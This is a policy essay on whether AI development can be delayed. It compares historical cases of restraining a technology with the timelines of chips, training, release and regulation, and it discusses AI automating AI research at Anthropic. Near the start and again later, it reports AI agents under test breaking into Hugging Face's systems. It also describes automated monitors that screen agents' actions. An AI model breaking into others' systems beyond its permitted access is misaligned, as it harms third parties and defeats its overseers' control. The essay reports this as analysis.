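In July 2026, after Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote their paper, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported this in August. The break-in weakens their claim that there has been no significant harm, although it was far from a disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's sense. It also supports Koh and Sanguanmoo's point about learning, since people found out what these agents would do by running large numbers of them.

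The break-in doesn't show that a pause in 2023 would have helped. A six-month pause might only have delayed the break-in until early 2027, unless developers had used the time to get better at containing their agents. The break-in matters more for what a regulator should do now. Under an adaptive limit, an incident like this is a reason to leave the cap unchanged until developers can explain what went wrong, even if the 2023 letter was premature.

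## What has stopped, slowed or reordered technologies in the past?

In 1974 molecular biologists imposed something close to an adaptive limit on themselves. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, and some feared the technique could create dangerous microbes. That April the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at MIT. In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but the voluntary moratorium was "universally observed".

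The moratorium was narrow and meant to be temporary. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that it covered only the experiments Berg's group thought most dangerous, namely those with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. It lasted about seven months. American government guidelines followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them in the early 1980s, so the episode probably set the field back by two or three years at most. Commercial preparations continued throughout, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. Compliance rested on trust, and a laboratory that secretly broke the moratorium would have left no record.

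Other attempts to restrain technologies have targeted funding, raw materials, knowledge, weapons and consumer goods. The target determines who must cooperate for the restraint to work and what everyone else can do instead.

### Research without federal money

A government can refuse to fund research without banning it. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but extracting them destroys an embryo. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from the biotechnology company Geron because American law barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush agreed to fund research on existing cell lines, but not on any derived later. Private and state funding remained legal. Researchers who used both eligible and ineligible lines had to keep two physically separate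 laboratories.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect by counting how often later articles cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells. It compared these counts with citations to founding papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also dates from 1998 but was not subject to such a policy. If American authors fell behind foreign ones by more in stem cells than in RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause. American output was 35–40% below the expected level, but most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they found other funders. The shortfall was also smaller for papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners.

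Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted articles instead of citations and found no significant overall effect. They compared shares of the world's articles up to 2010:

| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
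| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Scientists published only 42 articles on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's paper, so a dip in 2001–2003 barely shows in a total of 1,847. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, but the first figure is based on a handful of articles. The most likely explanation is a real delay of two or three years, followed by recovery.

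Other funders account for much of the recovery. American states provided $250 million for this research in 2007, about ten times what the federal government had spent on it in 2005. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2012) also found that the American contribution had not declined and that state funding for stem cells had partly exceeded federal funding. The work became concentrated in a few places, and California alone produced 30% of American articles.

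Countries such as Germany and Japan went further than the United States, typically banning research on human embryonic stem cells while allowing work on other kinds. Their share of human embryonic stem-cell research was less than half their share of other stem-cell research (last row of the table). The bans therefore held the research back there for about a decade, although local attitudes may explain part of the gap. The bans may not have reduced the world's total, because scientists elsewhere took up the work. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a chance to gain recognition.

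Whether Bush's policy worked depends on its aim. If he wanted to keep taxpayers from paying for the further destruction of embryos, it succeeded, because no federal money went to research on newer cell lines until March 2009. American work on deriving new lines, which the policy targeted most directly, also fell by about 6% relative to the country's other research in the field, according to Vakili and colleagues. But if he wanted to prevent the research, the policy failed, because other funders paid for it.

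### Uranium

Nobody has found a replacement for the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, whereas states and charities could replace federal money. Producing either material in a usable form takes large, expensive plants. Sandberg says governments failed to keep the general principles of the bomb secret but could restrict materials, processes and key components. American export controls on AI chips follow the same logic. Sandberg thinks non-proliferation has depended even more on political pressure than on legal restrictions.

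According to *Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Eighty years of restraint probably kept the number of nuclear-armed countries much lower than it would otherwise have been, but did not prevent the technology or take it away from the great powers.

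Part of this success was luck. As Sandberg points out, a nuclear chain reaction might not have required rare materials. If household ingredients had been enough, inspectors would have had little to monitor.

### Secret inventions

People have also tried to stop knowledge from spreading. In 1939 a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany couldn't use it. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret and could withhold the patent indefinitely. An inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

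Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used government archives to reconstruct how patent secrecy orders were issued and lifted. Four agencies reviewed patent applications. Any one of them could trigger an order by recommending it, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would lift it. An official at the time described a natural tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, covering inventions in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

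The mass release made it possible to measure the orders' effects, because an invention from 1940 had been secret for years and one from 1945 only for months. Gross compared each group with ordinary patents of the same type and year. Among companies without wartime research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. The gap was largest among patents filed three or four years after the secret one and faded among later ones. He concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make later inventors forget the originals.

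Secrecy also delayed products. Chemical terms that first appeared in secret patents were almost absent from Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 they were about as common as other new terms. Companies that received many secrecy orders in one field were less likely to patent in that field again, even in the late 1950s, after the orders had ended. Companies with government research contracts were largely unaffected, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions and had a customer for them.

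Gross tested whether the inventions stayed secret by tracking new technical words from the titles of secret patents. Until 1945, these words appeared no more often in other patents and in books than new words from ordinary patents did. Then their use jumped, and Gross gives "radar" and "penicillin" as examples. This is good evidence that the public didn't learn the secrets, but it can't show what foreign governments knew, because spies don't publish what they learn. Soviet agents obtained designs from the atomic bomb project, whose patents Gross left out of his analysis. The secrecy orders also restricted only who could use an invention, and the American military went on building radar throughout the war.

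In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. It classified encryption as a munition, limited exports and promoted a chip with built-in government access. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years. A programmer could publish software without asking anyone, whereas an inventor who wanted a patent had to give the Patent Office a full description and wait for its decision. Once a single copy of the software was abroad, the export rules could no longer contain it.

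### Weapons and consumer goods

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, and the ban took effect in July 1998. Sandberg quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross, which called it the first ban on a weapon before its use in battle since governments outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. Armed forces still developed lasers that dazzle people, which may partly circumvent the ban. An earlier treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, forbids changing the weather or the environment on a large scale as a weapon. The United States had seeded clouds during the Vietnam War, which ended two years before the treaty, but the results were unreliable, and nobody has a useful weather weapon today.

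Both bans have held, but neither required governments to give up much. Chemical weapons are a harder test, because armies had already used them and knew they worked. A treaty with an enforcement body has kept them much rarer than they could be, although some states have acquired and used them.

Restrictions on selling a technology often protect an existing industry. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers wanted it to. The recording industry got manufacturers to restrict digital audio tape, a format that would have let people at home make high-quality copies of music. This limited one device but did not stop copying, which file sharing later made easier than tape had. Years of prosecutions have not ended file sharing.

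One region can restrain a technology that others use freely. The European Union's restrictions have strongly limited genetically modified crops there, while farmers in the Americas grow them widely. The restrictions succeed if they are meant to give European shoppers and farmers what they prefer, but fail if they are meant to stop modified genes from spreading around the world.

### When do bans work?

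Sandberg concludes from such cases that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap, hard-to-monitor places, when the incentives are strong, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers. He adds that none of the bans he examined was completely effective.

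A ban can work without all three conditions. Nuclear weapons meet only the first. They fail the other two because many governments have wanted them and no single authority decides who may have them. The recombinant DNA moratorium arguably met none, because the experiments fitted in an ordinary laboratory, scientists were eager to do them and nobody could punish a violator. One explanation for such cases, from Sandberg, is that bans affect research more than the technology itself, because researchers usually work in the open, for organisations that obey the law, and depend on funding and reputation.

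Decades of drug prohibition left production and use widespread, and criminals kept inventing new drugs and smuggling methods, but scientific research into the drugs' effects fell drastically. A ban can therefore stop the most careful people in a field without stopping the least careful.

Governments can also create a point of enforcement where none exists. In 2006 the United States stopped its banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Determined gamblers found ways around the ban, but it kept an American online gambling market from growing. Banks were easier to police than gamblers because there were far fewer of them and they had more to lose.

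The conditions are a sensible checklist, but Sandberg drew them from the cases they explain, so the same cases can't confirm them. The checklist also gives no way to weigh one condition against another, and a technology like AI meets some of them better at one stage than at the next. For example, training a frontier model requires a large, visible data centre, but someone can copy its published weights to a hard drive in a few hours.

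### Restraint that leaves no record

Maas argues that restraint is more common than people assume. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The Soviet Union abandoned OGAS, an early plan for an internet-like network. Other technologies came late for odd reasons. English investors, for example, neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

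Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because failures of arms control are memorable, while unbuilt weapons end up in footnotes. Even when people find an unbuilt weapon, they can easily assume it would never have worked. *No True Scotland*, another essay by Maas, uses the wooden towers of the Kushan people to show how records mislead. Built near modern Peshawar in the second century, the towers were between 400 and 700 feet tall, far higher than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down and nobody now knows what they looked like. Similarly, a weapon that a committee rejected may leave only a memo, which may still be classified.

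This bias is real, but searching for cases of restraint introduces biases too. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many of them need much more analysis. Some are plainly not decisions to hold back. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle, until 1733, because nobody had thought of it. Other projects ended because they cost too much or because officials were fighting each other. These cases are good evidence that technology doesn't follow a fixed path, but weaker evidence that people can stop a technology they have come to fear.

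A list of successes also can't show how often restraint works. If all 160 cases were successful attempts, they might represent 80% of 200 attempts or 8% of 2,000. The nuclear programmes are more informative because historians have counted the abandoned ones as well as those that produced a bomb. Of the 31 to 38 programmes, nine, or about a quarter, have left their country with the weapon. However, the total includes countries that only considered building one, which can mean as little as a few meetings.

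According to Maas, past restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are absent or weaker for AI, so he recommends studying restraint as a backup strategy instead of relying on it.

### Can people restrain something they badly want?

The Mechanize founders' explanation, that people give up a technology only when it has a good substitute or few people want it, fits several of these cases. Armies that gave up blinding weapons could still shoot enemy soldiers, and weather weapons didn't work. The explanation also fits human cloning, which most countries banned after Dolly the sheep was cloned. Sandberg attributes the bans' success to very low demand, and Barnett and colleagues add that cloning people has been feasible for only about one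 generation. So the bans have never been seriously tested and provide little evidence about AI.

Nuclear weapons are a better test, since the Mechanize essay cites them as a technology without a substitute. They support the essay's claim that people will build such a technology somewhere. But most of the countries that started or considered a programme went without the bomb, despite its enormous military advantage. One reason is that an ally's protection could partly substitute for a country's own arsenal, as American protection did for Japan and West Germany. The United States offered this protection partly to discourage its allies from building bombs. Governments can therefore sometimes create a political substitute for a technology that otherwise has none.

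The research cases also count against the simple explanation, at least for limited periods. Biologists badly wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments and had no other method that did the same job, but they waited seven months. For about a decade, German and Japanese scientists largely kept to other kinds of stem cell, a partial substitute that leading researchers considered less promising.

The explanation best accounts for a technology being permanently absent worldwide. No case here clearly shows the whole world permanently giving up a technology that worked, had no substitute and offered a large, quick advantage. The explanation is much weaker for delays, for how many owners a technology has and for what happens within one country.

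It is also impossible to observe that a ban has stopped a technology permanently. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted about thirty years so far. A ban with a 9.5% chance of collapsing each year would still have a 5% chance of lasting thirty years, so we can't quite rule out that the laser ban is that fragile. Policymakers should treat even a successful ban as a delay of unknown length, and ask what people could do with the time.

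### Building the protection first

Delaying a dangerous technology can give people time to build protection against it. Suppose the dangerous technology is ten years away and the protection is twelve years away. A delay of three years, about as long as the American stem-cell policy achieved, would reverse the order. So would having the protection ready three years sooner. Differential technology development means advancing technologies that reduce risk and delaying those that increase it, so that protection arrives first. Bostrom proposed the idea, but Sandberg finds a possible precursor in ancient China, where the followers of Mo Zi taught cities to defend themselves against siege in the hope of making wars of conquest impractical.

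Sandberg distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. One kind, safety technologies, modifies the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for example, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorised use.

Defensive technologies protect people from a dangerous technology without changing it. A powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so Google, the American National Security Agency and others have been working on encryption that would withstand one. This is a favourable case for defence because people can foresee the threat precisely and test defences against it before it arrives.

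Substitute technologies provide the same benefit as the technologies they replace with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces fossil fuels. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would cut the price by about 89%. Early buyers paid far more for their electricity than they needed to, but they helped make solar power cheap for everyone later. Substitutes also make restraint easier, if the Mechanize founders are right about why restraint succeeds. A government that wants to ban a technology can start by paying for an alternative.

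Protective technologies need less agreement than bans. A ban that depends on ten developers abstaining can fail if one of them is optimistic enough to go ahead, whereas a vaccine needs only one of ten potential funders to pay for it. The ability to act alone, which causes the unilateralist's curse, benefits society in the vaccine case.

The main objection is that people are bad at telling which technologies are protective. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value, and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg replies that some cases are clear, such as solar power or a long-lived poison, and that forecasts are better when the danger follows from a technology's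 defining feature. For example, people could tell that an atomic bomb would be more destructive than dynamite before anyone built one. General-purpose technologies are much harder to judge because they have many uses.

Speeding up the right technology can also be very expensive. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably each brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and were driven by an arms race. Even when a protective technology is ready in time, it may go unused. The military resented the locks on nuclear weapons and was slow to adopt them, and some claim it deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

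Sandberg thinks the principle clearly favours alignment research, which aims to give AI systems the goal of behaving well, over research that only makes them more capable. The two are hard to separate, because a model that reliably does what people ask is also a better product, and its sales can pay for a more powerful one. People also disagree about which technology should come first. Some argue that developers should hurry to build a safe superintelligence because it would be the best protection against engineered pandemics and other dangers. Others think that AI is itself the danger and that protection against it isn't ready.

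## How long does each stage of AI development take?

A three-year delay, about what the American stem-cell policy achieved, would mean different things at different stages of AI development. It is shorter than the time it takes to build a chip plant. But it is nine times as long as open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights, have recently needed to catch up with the best closed models. Recent figures look like this:

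| Stage | How long it takes | Who decides | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chip plant | 4–5 years (about 2 to upgrade an old one) | Chip makers, investors, permit authorities | Building work, permits, announcements |
| Data centre | 1–2 years | Developers, cloud companies, local officials | Satellite images, permits |
| Electricity supply (US) | 4 years on average | Utilities and their regulators | Some permits and filings |
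| Research idea | Unknown | Researchers and their managers | What the company publishes |
| Pre-training | Months, with little reason to exceed about 9 | The developer | Very little |
| Post-training | Unknown | The developer | Very little |
| Evaluation | Unknown | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | What they publish |
| Internal use before release | Weeks or months | The developer | Almost nothing, unless the company invites someone in |
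| Release | Unknown | The developer | The model's behaviour |
| Catching up by open-weight developers | 4 months on average, 6–7 for cyber skills | Rival developers | Published weights and test scores |
| Adoption by firms | Years | Employers and customers | Surveys |
| Law (EU AI Act) | 5 years and 4 months | Legislators and regulators | Drafts, votes, rulings |

All the unknown durations belong to steps that a developer controls.

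### Chips, buildings and power

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a company needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of AI chips and one to two years to build a data centre that holds hundreds of thousands of them. Building a new cutting-edge chip plant takes four to five years, including permits. Upgrading an existing plant takes about two years, because the equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

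Companies have to wait longer for larger amounts of compute, and Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase adds about a year. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next, so a longer wait for one delays those that follow. Epoch therefore expects a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2035, rather than in 2030 as the earlier trend suggested.

There is little sign of that slowdown yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre even faster, in 122 days.

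Getting power to a data centre may take longer than building it. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that the shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, while the average wait for power is four years. The companies building the largest sites presumably arrange power before clearing the land, or generate their own.

These long waits don't delay each new model, because a finished data centre can train one model after another and companies build several centres at once. A decision to build a chip plant today mostly affects how much compute exists after 2030, while next year's models will run largely on chips that companies have already installed or ordered.

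Outsiders can see the physical stages best. Epoch estimates construction dates from satellite images, permits and company statements. It assumes that a site starts running about 150 days after the builders finish the roof, which gives outsiders about five months' notice. Capacity is harder to judge because Epoch infers it partly from the cooling equipment, and the true cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate, depending on fan speeds, which photographs don't show. In September 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

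### Training and what follows it

The time that frontier language models spend in training has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, as Epoch found, but it should stop growing at around nine months. A developer who starts later can use better chips and better methods. Suppose these together improve at rate g, and a training run of length L has to finish on a fixed date. A longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods, so the useful work it does is proportional to

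L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch estimates that methods improve threefold a year and that chip performance for the same money improves 1.35-fold, for a combined improvement of about fourfold a year. That makes g about 1.4 per year, so the longest sensible run is 8.6 months. Because the inputs are uncertain, the limit could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months.

The steps after training are harder to time, because companies rarely say when each one begins or ends. Epoch notes only that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement.

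METR, which reported on the Hugging Face break-in, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that METR describes under codenames. Anthropic finished training the first in July 2026, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. The first had therefore gone unreleased for at least three months when METR published its report on 5 November.

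People inside Anthropic could follow what its AI agents did almost as it happened. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action, usually within seconds, before the agent carried it out. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person.

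### AI that does AI research

If AI can do AI research, it may shorten the time spent on thinking, coding and running experiments. It could even shorten training. By the formula above, the longest sensible run would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8 if methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold. Building chip plants and power lines would speed up much less, at least until robots can do the work.

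Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) presented the company's internal measurements. In one test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold gain. In another test, models proposed a better next step than the human researcher's in 64% of 129 cases. But Anthropic had picked cases where the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary research decisions.

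Anthropic followed this in September with an index of how much of the work AI does, on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means working at AL4, the highest level any of the work had reached, where the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

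Claude can't make research much faster just by doing 26% of the work. If it instantly finished tasks that had taken 26% of everyone's time, the company would work only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, because everything else would take as long as before (Amdahl's law). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the slow step at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later company study, which found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

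In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card (the technical document published with a model) for Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

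METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, after allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure for well-defined tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

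In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence. In November, METR was just as sceptical of informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. That figure could still be consistent with METR's. If slightly more than half of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the company as a whole would work twice as fast.

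There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones AI improves at fastest, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but without the details nobody outside can check the result.

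The cause is less certain than the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it calls that figure very uncertain. Progress has sped up before for other reasons. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to a human invention, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

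Outsiders could easily have missed the change, because the case for a faster trend depends on models that only Anthropic and its guests had seen. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models can still argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting acceleration.

Even good access may not produce an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, the public did not hear of it for nearly four months.

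### Catching up

Once a developer releases a model, rivals can study it. Epoch reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index since January 2026. In April, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, had scored 153.5. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the average lag is more reliable than any one model's lag.

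How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026), compared models using people's votes on which answer was better. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. Developers can also train models to do well on public tests, which would make an open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it is.

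Leads among the top models are even shorter. By Epoch's count, the median model held first place on its index for about seven weeks.

These lags start when a closed model is released, but the model exists before then. If Anthropic's three months of private use were typical, an open-weight equivalent would appear about seven months after the original finished training, and for the first three of those months only the developer would know what was coming. Epoch expects frontier capabilities to become widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

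### Adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that fast progress in AI methods matters less than it seems. They distinguish this progress from the building of useful products and from adoption, which they argue can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. They compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period, which would leave time to notice problems and respond.

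American survey data mostly support them. The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they were using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that growth rate, the share would double in a little over two years. The survey counts even firms that use AI for one minor task, so deep changes to how firms work are probably further off.

AI use also varies between countries, as use of earlier technologies did. Anthropic found that use of Claude relative to working-age population rises strongly with a country's income. Singapore's use was 4.6 times the level expected from its population, and Nigeria's was 0.2 times.

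Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about effects that depend on many people changing how they work, such as job losses or gains. But a single user can cause some harms. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, they publish the corrected code before the update reaches everyone, and an attacker can use the correction to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, and it did so for six Firefox releases. This danger doesn't depend on the share of firms using AI, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers.

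To counter misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to sit outside the model, where the harm would occur, and they point out that defenders can also use AI to find flaws. In the Firefox case, delivering updates sooner would help. But defenders have to write and install the updates before an attacker exploits the flaw, and slow adoption of AI by everyone else doesn't give them any extra time.

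### Law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, five years and four months after the proposal, which is sixteen times the average open-weight lag.

Governments can move faster. The American executive order on AI of October 2023 came less than a year after ChatGPT's release, but the next president revoked it fifteen months later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that Japan, South Korea and Italy have passed national AI laws, though its chairs conclude that AI is "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt."

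The stability condition gives a rough sense of the mismatch. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2024, it found a doubling time of about three months, and later estimates are closer to four. If a problem doubled every four months, a regulator who responded in proportion to it would need a loop delay below 5.8 months to meet the stability condition, and the AI Act took eleven times that long.

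This is an illustration, not a forecast. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and no regulator adjusts its rules in proportion to a time horizon. METR also can't measure the latest models well. It found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

The European Union's next response doesn't have to take five years, because that time was mostly spent creating the Commission's powers. The Commission now only has to notice a problem, investigate and issue an order. Nobody knows yet how long that will take, because the powers are only a few months old.

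## Which interventions work before and during training?

A developer can stop a training run the same afternoon it decides to. A government that restricts chips may wait years for an effect, because the chips it has already let through keep working. Limits on electricity, laws that apply above a compute threshold, and choices about training data take effect at speeds between these two.

| Intervention | What it acts on | What triggers it | How soon it takes effect | Evidence of an effect | Main leaks |
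|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | A country's supply of compute | Rivalry between states | A year or more | Complaints of shortage; size of delay unknown | Smuggling, renting abroad, redesigned or domestic chips |
| Power and siting limits | New data centres | Strain on the grid | About two years | Projects that moved | Other regions, on-site generators |
| Compute thresholds | Legal duties | FLOP used in training | At once, after years of lawmaking | None yet on outcomes | Better methods |
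| Data filtering | What a model knows | A developer's view of which subjects are dangerous | The next model | Experiments on small models | Search tools, further training, unfiltered models |
| Pausing training | One developer's runs | An incident | Hours | Flaws found and fixed | Other developers |
| Safety cases | Whether a run may continue | A planned checkpoint | Before the next stage | Very little yet | False assumptions, lenient reviewers |

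### Chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses American exports, began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the aim is to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier AI.

Suppose a country has as much compute as its rivals and then can't buy any more chips, while the rivals double their compute every seven months, as the largest data centres have recently done. The country would have 30% of its rivals' compute after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. So even a perfect embargo does little in its first few months, and this one has been far from perfect.

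Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, responded to the 2022 rule by selling Chinese customers chips with slower connections between them. BIS took a year to restrict these chips too, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Chinese companies also stockpiled Nvidia's chips. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that they had ordered $5 billion worth.

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* mentions the alleged smuggling of servers worth $2.5 billion through intermediaries. At about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost, that would be around 60,000 chips.

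China's own chips also weaken the controls, though more slowly. The controls encourage their production, since companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

A Chinese company could also try to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that such sales need a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that a gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's newest chips without a licence for 18 months, although Trump administration officials disputed that the gap existed.

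### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing anything. BIS published an explicit rule on this in November 2026, just over four years after the first controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

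At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and almost eleven years to perform 10²⁶. That is too slow to train a frontier model but fast enough for experiments. A company could also rent 750 chips at each of several data centres. The rule adds together sites that are linked to share work, as a single large training run would require, but a company can serve customers from unlinked sites.

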